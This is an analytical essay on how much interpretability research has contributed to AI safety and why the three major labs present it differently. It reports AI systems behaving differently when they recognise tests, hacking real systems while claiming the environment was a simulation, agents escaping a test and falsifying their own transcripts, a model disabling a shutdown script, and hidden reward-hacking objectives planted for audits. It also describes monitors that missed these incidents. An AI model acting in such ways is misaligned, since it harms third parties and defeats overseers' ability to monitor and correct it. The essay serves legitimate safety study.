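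## How much have the showcased methods done for safety?

A business customer can measure whether a repaired model makes fewer mistakes, but safety is harder to measure because the most important failures are rare and a model may hide them. The best evidence comes from tests that interpretability could have failed, such as a comparison with a simpler method or a search for a deliberately planted fault. In tests published since 2025, looking inside models has sometimes revealed things that their behaviour did not show. But SAEs, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, have mostly done no better than simpler techniques when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

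### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of SAEs on the practical task of detecting from a model's activations whether a user's request had a harmful purpose. A company could run such a detector on every request with little extra computation, since the model already produces the activations.

The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors there is. It takes the list of activations, x, and calculates

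score = w · x + b

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from examples of harmful and harmless requests, and a high score means "harmful". The SAE version replaces the raw activations with the strengths of a few features:

score = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x) + b

If k is small, a person can read the features' labels and see what the detector relies on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recalls also predicting that such a detector would work better on data unlike its training examples. An ordinary probe might learn a coincidental pattern in those examples, such as harmful requests being shorter, whereas a feature for weapons should still respond to weapons in unfamiliar text.

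The prediction failed. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A detector with one SAE feature could not fit its training examples. One with about 20 features fitted them and worked on new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar kinds, so the SAE had probably discarded information needed for detection.

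SAEs did similarly poorly on tasks such as unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), which Casper had wished Anthropic would try. Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, so it was reporting a failure of its own work as well as of Anthropic's favourite method.

The result counts against SAEs more than against interpretability, because a linear probe also reads the model's activations. The task also suited the probe, since someone had already chosen what to detect and collected examples of it. The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. For instance, SAEs helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

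### Four teams and a hidden objective

In the same month, Anthropic published the red-team experiment that Amodei later cited in his essay. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the systems that rate answers during training. They gave it documents describing dozens of invented biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents. This is evidence that it had learned a general objective, because habits learned for the trained biases would not have covered the others.

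Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used techniques that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour.

The game can't show how much the SAEs contributed, because every team that could use them also had the training data.

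| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With the model's weights | Three teams, all successful | Not tried |
| Without the weights | Not tried | One team, unsuccessful |

A team with only the data could have shown whether the documents about reward models were enough to reveal the objective, and one with only the weights could have shown whether SAEs could find it without those documents. One failure is also very little evidence, because if all four teams had been equally likely to be the one that failed, it would have been the restricted team a quarter of the time. Marks and colleagues later studied eight techniques individually, but by then they knew the objective.

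A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but it would be unlikely to find documents that describe the fault so plainly. The game is still a good kind of test, because the teams could fail and someone knew the right answer. Google DeepMind's team recommends it as a template for testing whether researchers understand what happens inside a system, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks SAEs have proved useful for.

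### When misalignment fell to 0%

The most useful published case involved a fault that nobody had planted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misalignment, which put the model in situations where it might misbehave. The measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

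Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to make the model less aware that it was being tested. They computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, only one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

Behavioural tests alone would have falsely reassured Anthropic. The obvious alternative, writing tests realistic enough to fool a capable model, is hard and probably gets harder with each new model. Neel Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's change of direction, with the Anthropic case.

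SAEs did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts, although they had usually beaten this kind of method in Templeton and colleagues' own comparison. Lindsey's team also didn't need to understand the model in depth. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the project wasn't really mechanistic interpretability, although it suited people experienced in working with model internals.

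The 8% figure could be too high or too low. Steering might cause misbehaviour by itself. For example, if the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with one for "something is wrong here, so be careful", subtracting it would make the model more reckless as well as less suspicious. Researchers can check for general damage by subtracting random directions of the same size, but these are unlikely to affect caution specifically. The steering also only partly suppressed the model's awareness of tests, so the rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%. The figure comes from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, so it doesn't indicate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved with ordinary users.

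### Reading Mythos 5 after the fact

Anthropic now includes interpretability evidence in its system cards. Its investigation of four security incidents shows more clearly what this evidence adds, because the company used several methods on the same transcripts and compared how much it trusted each one.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It was asked to hack a fictional company in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and given it real internet access. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

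In July, Anthropic took this written reasoning largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, and later retreated from the letter. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

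Interpretability is supposed to help when a model's words may not match its beliefs. Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into a paragraph of plain English, and the template lens, which measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. When Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, the NLA's text suggested that the environment was real.

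These effects are small, and NLAs also sometimes produce false descriptions. One described a "real Stripe Checkout page" when the model had written that the page was simulated. The word "real" may have appeared only because payment pages in a model's training text are nearly always real. The 19% would be more informative alongside the rate for exercises that really were simulated.

Anthropic did run one such check on another model in the incidents, an unreleased research model. Asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, this model said no in 225 of 300 answers, then carried on with the task in 210 of them. The NLA consistently indicated rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The value of this comparison depends on how many answers there were of the second kind. If they were just the remaining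 15, a tool that raised the alarm at random in 4.8% of answers would still find nothing in them almost half the time:

(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

Experiments that needed no access to the model's activations produced much larger effects. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. Stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but recognising the evidence made little difference to its actions, since it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

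Anthropic concluded that the internal evidence "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about the edited transcripts and the interpretability results. On its research page, Anthropic describes its plain-language techniques more confidently, as "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning".

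Written reasoning is not an adequate substitute, however. Anthropic tested monitors that read it and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real. This is a good reason to develop evidence that doesn't depend on a model's own account. But Anthropic's cyber classifiers and new live monitors would have stopped the attack without such evidence.

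People and AI systems found the incidents by reading records of what the models did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then about 481 million, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The UK's AI Security Institute found a separate set of problems while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

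Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but its audits before release did not reveal anything this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Interpretability could not easily make up for this, because researchers can't read what a model computes in a situation until the model has faced it.

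### METR's view of the evidence

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses its tests of Claude to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. It considers severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment that draws partly on interpretability. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

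METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had already questioned the alignment assessment in March, when it reviewed an earlier report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the assessment was, since the model's awareness of tests might have weakened it.

METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

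METR's review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The criticism applies to the whole case, not just interpretability, but it shows how little a safety case can currently rely on these methods. Limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve, and somebody will then need evidence about the models' goals.

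### Nanda on deceptive AI

Many people have argued that developers must look inside a model because a deceptive one could fake good behaviour. In a May 2025 essay, Nanda agreed that behaviour can mislead but argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI either. SAEs leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether the model is honest or their tools missed the deception.

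*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda co-wrote, describes more obstacles. The errors in SAEs show no sign of disappearing, and models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their computations harder to trace. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, making an important part look unimportant.

Nanda did not conclude that interpretability was useless for safety. He wanted it as one imperfect layer among several, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive models and internal tests catch 50%. If the two fail independently, the share that escapes both is

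0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

so the internal tests cut the misses from 20% to 10%. But if the models that fool the behavioural tests are always among those that fool the internal ones, 20% still escape and the second layer adds nothing.

So the value of the extra layer depends heavily on whether the methods fail together. There is good reason to expect that they won't, because a model can probably control what it writes more easily than what it computes. Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved impeccably on tests, but a change to its activations revealed the problem. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason for doubt, because the same missing test meant there was no evidence of either kind.

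OpenAI also relies on several layers. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests of known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to expose faults. Interpretability is not one of the three, though auditors can use it, as the teams in Anthropic's game did.

### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Christopher Potts of Stanford University defends the field but concedes more about safety than most of its defenders do. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025.

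Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which don't daunt biologists. This is a fair reply to people who think neural networks are too complex to explain, but it is less useful for judging how long explaining them will take, since people can build and rerun a system without being able to summarise how it works.

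Others object that interpretability has not improved AI. Potts answers with examples, including a 2013 technique for visualising image networks that led to a record-setting image classifier. He also cites induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, whose discovery influenced some newer model designs. But Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, a definition so broad that it would be surprising if interpretability had not helped.

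Potts calls the objection about safety the "hardest-hitting" one. His test case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits or activations contributed. Such a contribution would have convinced Potts, but he wrote, "I still don't have a success story to point to here."

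The Sonnet 4.5 case, which became public the following month, partly fills this gap. Interpretability exposed a problem that ordinary tests had missed, but it did not fix the model.

Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend heavily on teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would rely on them in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes and the opposition grow. The Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that some of these tests had already begun to fail.

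Potts ends by listing fields that people once dismissed, such as number theory before modern encryption. These examples are encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody keeps a list of the dismissed fields that stayed useless. He also advises interpretability researchers to diversify away from AI safety. This advice is striking because the company that has most publicly tied the two together co-organised the meeting.

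### The bridge and the single pair of prompts

Simpler methods have produced better safety results than the most publicised ones. Golden Gate Claude and the illustrated papers relied on huge dictionaries of features. The most useful published result came from one pair of prompts, and the best detector of harmful requests was a linear probe. Neither would make much of a public demo, partly because visitors can't chat with a probe.

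The gap between the showcased methods and those that have helped with safety is narrower than it first appears. Golden Gate Claude demonstrated steering, and steering revealed Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour. A simpler method replaced the resource-intensive way of finding a direction, but researchers still changed the model's behaviour by changing a direction. Publicity also tends to go to discoveries, and SAEs and attribution graphs are most useful for making them. The finding that a model plans its rhymes in advance is more memorable than an accurate detector, and researchers might not have thought to look for it.

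Even so, someone who followed only the showcases would have the wrong idea of which tools safety researchers depend on. Simple probes, edited transcripts and AI systems that read millions of logs have received much less attention than Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot altered so that it described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Judging the bet by what people knew

Disappointing results in 2025 do not show that funding SAEs in 2023 or 2024 was a mistake. Suppose a company thought that SAEs had a 10% chance of becoming a reliable way to read a model's thoughts, and that success would be worth 50 times the cost of the research. The expected benefit was

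0.1 × 50 = 5 times the cost

even though the research would fail nine times in ten. If the true chance was only 1%, the expected benefit was half the cost and the company should have spent its money elsewhere. But failure was likely in both cases, at 90% and 99%. Seeing the research fail therefore favours the pessimistic estimate by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which is hardly enough to settle whether the bet was wise.

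Failed research can also produce useful information and skills. Google DeepMind found in its comparison that linear probes work very well and take little compute, which is useful to anyone building a monitor. Internal evidence may also become more valuable if models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

It is fairer to judge the researchers on how they pursued the bet. Google DeepMind's team criticises itself for learning little, in the six months after Anthropic's work on a one-layer model, about whether SAEs could fulfil their promise. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few features, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful. It says it would have learned more, and sooner, from practical tasks with measurable results. A company could have compared SAEs with linear probes on such tasks in 2024 for far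 less than the cost of a 34-million-feature dictionary, because linear probes take very little compute to train.

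## Why do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI show different amounts of interpretability work?

Anthropic published more interpretability work than Google DeepMind or OpenAI before anyone knew whether the work would be useful. Its founders' interests best explain that early lead. Its research aims have since moved towards Google DeepMind's, but it still presents its results much more elaborately. Different beliefs about what works therefore probably don't explain the difference in presentation.

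### Thirty-five posts out of 232

Interpretability accounts for much of Anthropic's most famous research but a modest share of what the company publishes. On 1 December 2026 its *Research* page listed 232 posts by seven teams. Of these, 35 (15%) were on interpretability, slightly fewer than the 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI models can do.

Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes for other researchers on a separate site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which added at least two papers and two short updates in October and November 2025. The team asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting. The October 2026 update covered one project, an improved version of the Jacobian lens.

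Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes progress updates on LessWrong, and OpenAI announces projects on its own site, so counting each company's posts would compare different kinds of publication. The 2024 count of papers by Delaney and colleagues is a fairer comparison. Most of the mechanistic interpretability papers in it came from Anthropic, but the count ended before Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed direction.

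Some interpretability work never gets its own post. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team read records of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning to look for odd behaviour. The team found some awareness of being tested and something resembling frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google discussed this briefly in the model's safety report, though a company looking for publicity could have given that line much more attention.

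### Google DeepMind gives up on complete explanations

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, they would work directly on problems that matter for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks) turns out well. They would favour problems where their experience with model internals gave them an advantage, and judge their progress by practical tasks.

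In their scheme, researchers start from a real goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a "proxy task", an experiment on today's models that measures progress towards the goal. For example, they might try to suppress a model's ability to recognise tests. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had come closer to the real goal. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

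The team made the change partly because it was disappointed by how little progress ambitious work had made, both its own and other people's, and partly because models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but had seen only minor examples before 2025. The team also wanted results within about ten years, and thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to favour research that would produce results by then.

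Their study of shutdown shows the new approach in practice. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that asking for the next one would trigger its shutdown. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Methods that examine a model's internals take a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the researchers read its written reasoning first. Gemini seemed confused by instructions to both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation.

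The team no longer thinks that examining internals is inherently more rigorous than studying behaviour. The shutdown case supports this view, because changing the instructions tested the explanation directly. But the explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research group that repeated the experiment, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

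The change also widened the team's scope. The team had previously concentrated on work that both used a model's internals and aimed to explain the model. It now also does work that meets only one of these criteria, such as steering a model without fully understanding it, or explaining a model's behaviour from its written reasoning.

Three weeks later, the company announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, although the team had already made SAEs a lower priority. Large releases take months to prepare, so a company's publications can lag well behind its researchers' views.

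### Did the team need to prove itself useful to Google?

Nanda and colleagues expected people to suspect that they had changed course to prove their value to their employer. They answered that they had a lot of autonomy and sincerely believed in the new approach. They added that people outside AI companies, including Stephen Casper, had argued for something similar.

Outsiders can't check how much autonomy the team has, and employees probably wouldn't announce that they lacked it. The second part of the answer is stronger, because Casper, who had no stake in the team's standing at Google, was asking for practical tests of SAEs in May 2024. The choice of tasks also supports the team, since researchers who mainly wanted to please product managers would more likely work on making Gemini cheaper or more accurate than on finding out why it resists being shut down.

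An interpretability team can benefit from being useful even if it did not plan to be. It is presumably easier to justify funding for work that contributes to Gemini's safety reports than for a ten-year attempt to explain every neuron.

### Newton, Darwin and the ten-year deadline

The most forceful objection came from a commenter on LessWrong, who thought the team's reasoning would steer people away from important science, because curiosity often drives great discoveries and nobody can predict their effects in advance. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

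Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded this. They wrote that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that they disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expected the field to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. Their own rule is to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether the findings are real. Researchers can extend the period if they make a deliberate decision to.

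The objection is much stronger against a whole field that works this way than against one team. It would be a loss if nobody tried to understand neural networks fully, but Google DeepMind's team doesn't have to be the one that tries. Another commenter, more sympathetic to the team, replied that most of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

The first commenter also worried that practical tasks could become political. A project to stop models from acting differently when tested could end up producing evidence to convince "politicians and lab leaders". The commenter thought pragmatic interpretability had this problem less than many other kinds of safety work. Practical research can also be good publicity. A supporter of the change thought it suited a large laboratory partly because the team could take on "relevant and impressive" tasks.

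Choosing whatever works now is also technically risky. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by forcing its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is". Another commenter expected this to work less well as models become smart enough to recognise the trick. A team that relied on it might neglect methods for reading a model's internals until it needed them. The commenter suggested comparing methods on models that researchers had deliberately taught about the trick.

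Four days after the announcement, OpenAI's Gao (2025) published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the attempt to understand neural networks completely. He argued that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is going on. He disagreed with reports that this ambitious programme was dead, and pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. He said in the comments that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily his team's. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both sides miss something, and introduces a method in which researchers train an AI system to do the interpreting.

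### OpenAI's ambitious bet

OpenAI has published less interpretability work than Anthropic, but some of it is original. In May 2023 its researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text, then comparing the predictions with the neuron's real activations. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI released the explanations and the code.

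In June 2024 OpenAI followed Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, the largest of which had 16 million features. In November 2025 it tried making the model itself easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers trained small models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in a program. What remained was often simple enough to follow by hand.

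For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits clearer but the model less capable. OpenAI's researchers found it hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas commercial models have billions. Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced models. The OpenAI researchers called their work "a very ambitious bet" and admitted that mechanistic interpretability had so far been "less immediately useful".

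In December 2025, the company with the least visible interpretability programme was pursuing one of the field's most ambitious goals, so a company's willingness to publicise this work doesn't necessarily reflect its ambition.

For practical safety, OpenAI relies more on reading what its models write. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this is an argument for monitoring what models write, which is different from reading what they compute.

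METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. According to Henry, neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either.

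Someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's internals despite the missing words, though it is unclear how much that would have added. When Anthropic used interpretability to investigate Mythos 5's attack on outside systems, it found the internal evidence weak. But a transcript that the model may have edited is a poor sole source of evidence, and OpenAI's later work with Goodfire suggests that it wanted another source.

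### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team has also shifted from trying to understand models completely to doing work that should help with safety soon. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team mainly aims to monitor misalignment that models don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science on how models think and how their training generalises to new situations.

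Lindsey argues that reading activations directly has become more urgent because models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Recent incidents have also added to the interpretability work, because investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team wants to predict what a given kind of training will do.

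He lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the growing needs. This is unusually direct evidence that Anthropic does interpretability partly to communicate with the public. Such communication has a good safety justification, since victims, regulators and other developers all need to know why a model caused harm. It also lets the company influence how its own failures are understood. In the Mythos 5 case, however, the deeper investigation made the account less flattering, because it cast some doubt on an explanation that Anthropic had first accepted.

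The new priorities have brought new methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains the tool that it used on Mythos 5. One copy of the model, V, turns a set of activations x into a passage of English t, and a second copy, R, tries to recover the activations from the passage alone:

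t = V(x)

x̂ = R(t)

Training rewards the pair for making x̂ close to x. If the passage leaves out something important, R can't recover it, so V learns to include it. Training doesn't explicitly reward V for writing passages that are true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader. In tests on three Claude models, the passages became more informative as training went on.

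Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They also tested the tool on a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This addresses a gap in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which every team that could examine the model's internals also had its training data.

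The tool's output is ordinary English, so it also suits demonstrations. Anthropic calls its public summary of the research "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". On the same page, it describes its shift from mapping internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models as "an evolving approach".

### The least visible method

When the companies describe their strategies, they write much less about data attribution than about circuits or written reasoning. Anthropic did some of the early large-scale work in 2023, when its researchers applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. Lindsey is interested in a related question, how training generalises. Nanda and colleagues don't include data attribution among the simple methods they advise researchers to try first.

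They do supervise work on what training teaches a model. In one project, every training example contained a misleading clue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. This let them control what the model learned, but it didn't identify which examples were responsible.

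Companies may rarely show data attribution work because it is expensive. They may also avoid public demos because these would reveal what is in their training data, which they keep private for commercial and legal reasons. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge, revealed nothing so sensitive. If privacy is why companies rarely show data attribution work, we can't infer much from their public work about how much they do internally.

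### Five explanations for the gap

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People visible | 20 authors on one paper (May 2026) | 8 authors on its strategy post (December 2025) | A team led by Dan Mossing (November 2025) |
| Usual format | Illustrated web papers, plain-language posts, short updates | Long forum posts, papers | Papers with company announcements |
| Released tools | Circuit tracing (May 2025), activation-to-text tools for open models (May 2026), improved Jacobian lens (October 2026) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Neuron explanations and code (May 2023) |
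| Circuit analysis | Former main focus, now a smaller part | One bet among several | Small sparse models (November 2025) |
| Written reasoning | Monitored, with growing concern about its limits | A first resort in investigations | A main practical safeguard |
| Data attribution | Influence functions (2023), interest in generalisation (2026) | Related work on what training teaches | Not prominent in its strategy |

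The founders' history explains the early difference well. Chris Olah's research on circuits is older than Anthropic, so the programme began before the company had customers to attract. According to Frontier Voices' *Interpretability*, an unsigned summary of the companies' views, Amodei presents interpretability as one of the core reasons he and his co-founders left OpenAI. Founders have an interest in making their company's history sound coherent, but Olah's earlier papers support this account.

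An early lead can also grow by itself, because specialists like to work where many others already do. Mossing, who worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations, still led the company's mechanistic interpretability team in November 2025, according to an MIT Technology Review passage quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025). Six months later he was a co-author of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation. Nanda, however, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind.

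Reputation explains how laboratories present their interpretability research better than it explains the research itself. Anthropic's research page says the company works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", so having no interpretability results to show would be embarrassing. Google has far more established businesses to protect, and most people know OpenAI for ChatGPT. In the year Anthropic's team turned to practical safety work, the company also published a paper on emotions with a video summary and one on theories of consciousness with invited commentaries. Incident investigations don't require videos or commentaries. But the illustrated style is older than Anthropic, so the researchers' own taste may have preserved it as much as concern for the brand did.

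Each of the three labs has the weights of its own models, so access to models can't explain why one does more interpretability work. But whether a lab publishes its weights affects what it can release. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so it can also release sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that outsiders can use with those models. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, and its online demo of the improved Jacobian lens runs on Alibaba's Qwen model. It can show the public results about Claude itself only through papers and demos that it controls.

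Internal access to models and training records may matter more. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues said that Lindsey's group, which then had five people, succeeded partly because it was among the first to examine new Claude models and had private training records. A team with this access can make interesting discoveries quickly, which gives the company more to show.

Cost does not seem to explain the difference, because Google is the richest of the three and should then show the most interpretability work. Cost does influence which methods researchers choose, as in the shutdown study. Nanda and colleagues also found that each layer of complexity in a method adds code and places for mistakes, and warned that nobody will use a tool that is too complicated. These pressures favour probes and written reasoning over attribution graphs at all three companies.

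Beliefs about what works explain the direction of the laboratories' research better than they explain the amount of publicity it receives. Gao's optimism about full understanding did not make OpenAI the most visible of the three, and Anthropic's move towards Google DeepMind's position has not yet made it less visible. But Lindsey's announcement is only days old, and work already under way takes time to appear. If beliefs explain the difference in publicity, Anthropic should publish fewer grand illustrated papers and more incident reports and tests of monitors over the next year or two. If it keeps publishing the illustrated papers as before, branding, hiring and taste become more likely explanations.

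### Changing direction in public

Google DeepMind moved researchers away from SAEs, a disappointing method, and explained why publicly, as we would expect if the company were motivated by safety. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, thanked Nanda for writing about the change and added that "Most people pivot quietly." A company interested only in looking good would have had little reason to publish the team's criticism of its own work.

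When the two labs lowered the priority of this research, Anthropic risked more than Google, because the research had made it famous and far less of Google's reputation depends on it. Anthropic's decision is therefore stronger evidence that it will give up a flattering project for a more useful one. Its public explanation is softer than Google's, since Lindsey mostly cites new problems that need attention, while Nanda and colleagues at Google said plainly that progress had disappointed them. That candour may also have helped Google's team persuade specialists to adopt its approach.

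The two changes do not reflect independent judgments of ambitious interpretability. Nanda and colleagues thanked Lindsey and several other Anthropic researchers for comments on a draft of their post, and Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 was their leading example. The researchers read one another's results, so they may share mistakes.

Both changes are evidence against the idea that scientific taste alone keeps the research going, since people who cared only about the beauty of circuits would have kept studying them. They are weaker evidence about whether the motive is safety or commercial, because monitoring agents and finding out why they misbehave protect both the public and a company that sells agents to businesses.

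Outsiders can weigh these two decisions only because the companies announced them. If a laboratory gave up on a method without saying so, outsiders would see only that it published less about it. OpenAI's thinner record could result from an unannounced decision like this, from having fewer people on the work, or from less interest in publicity.
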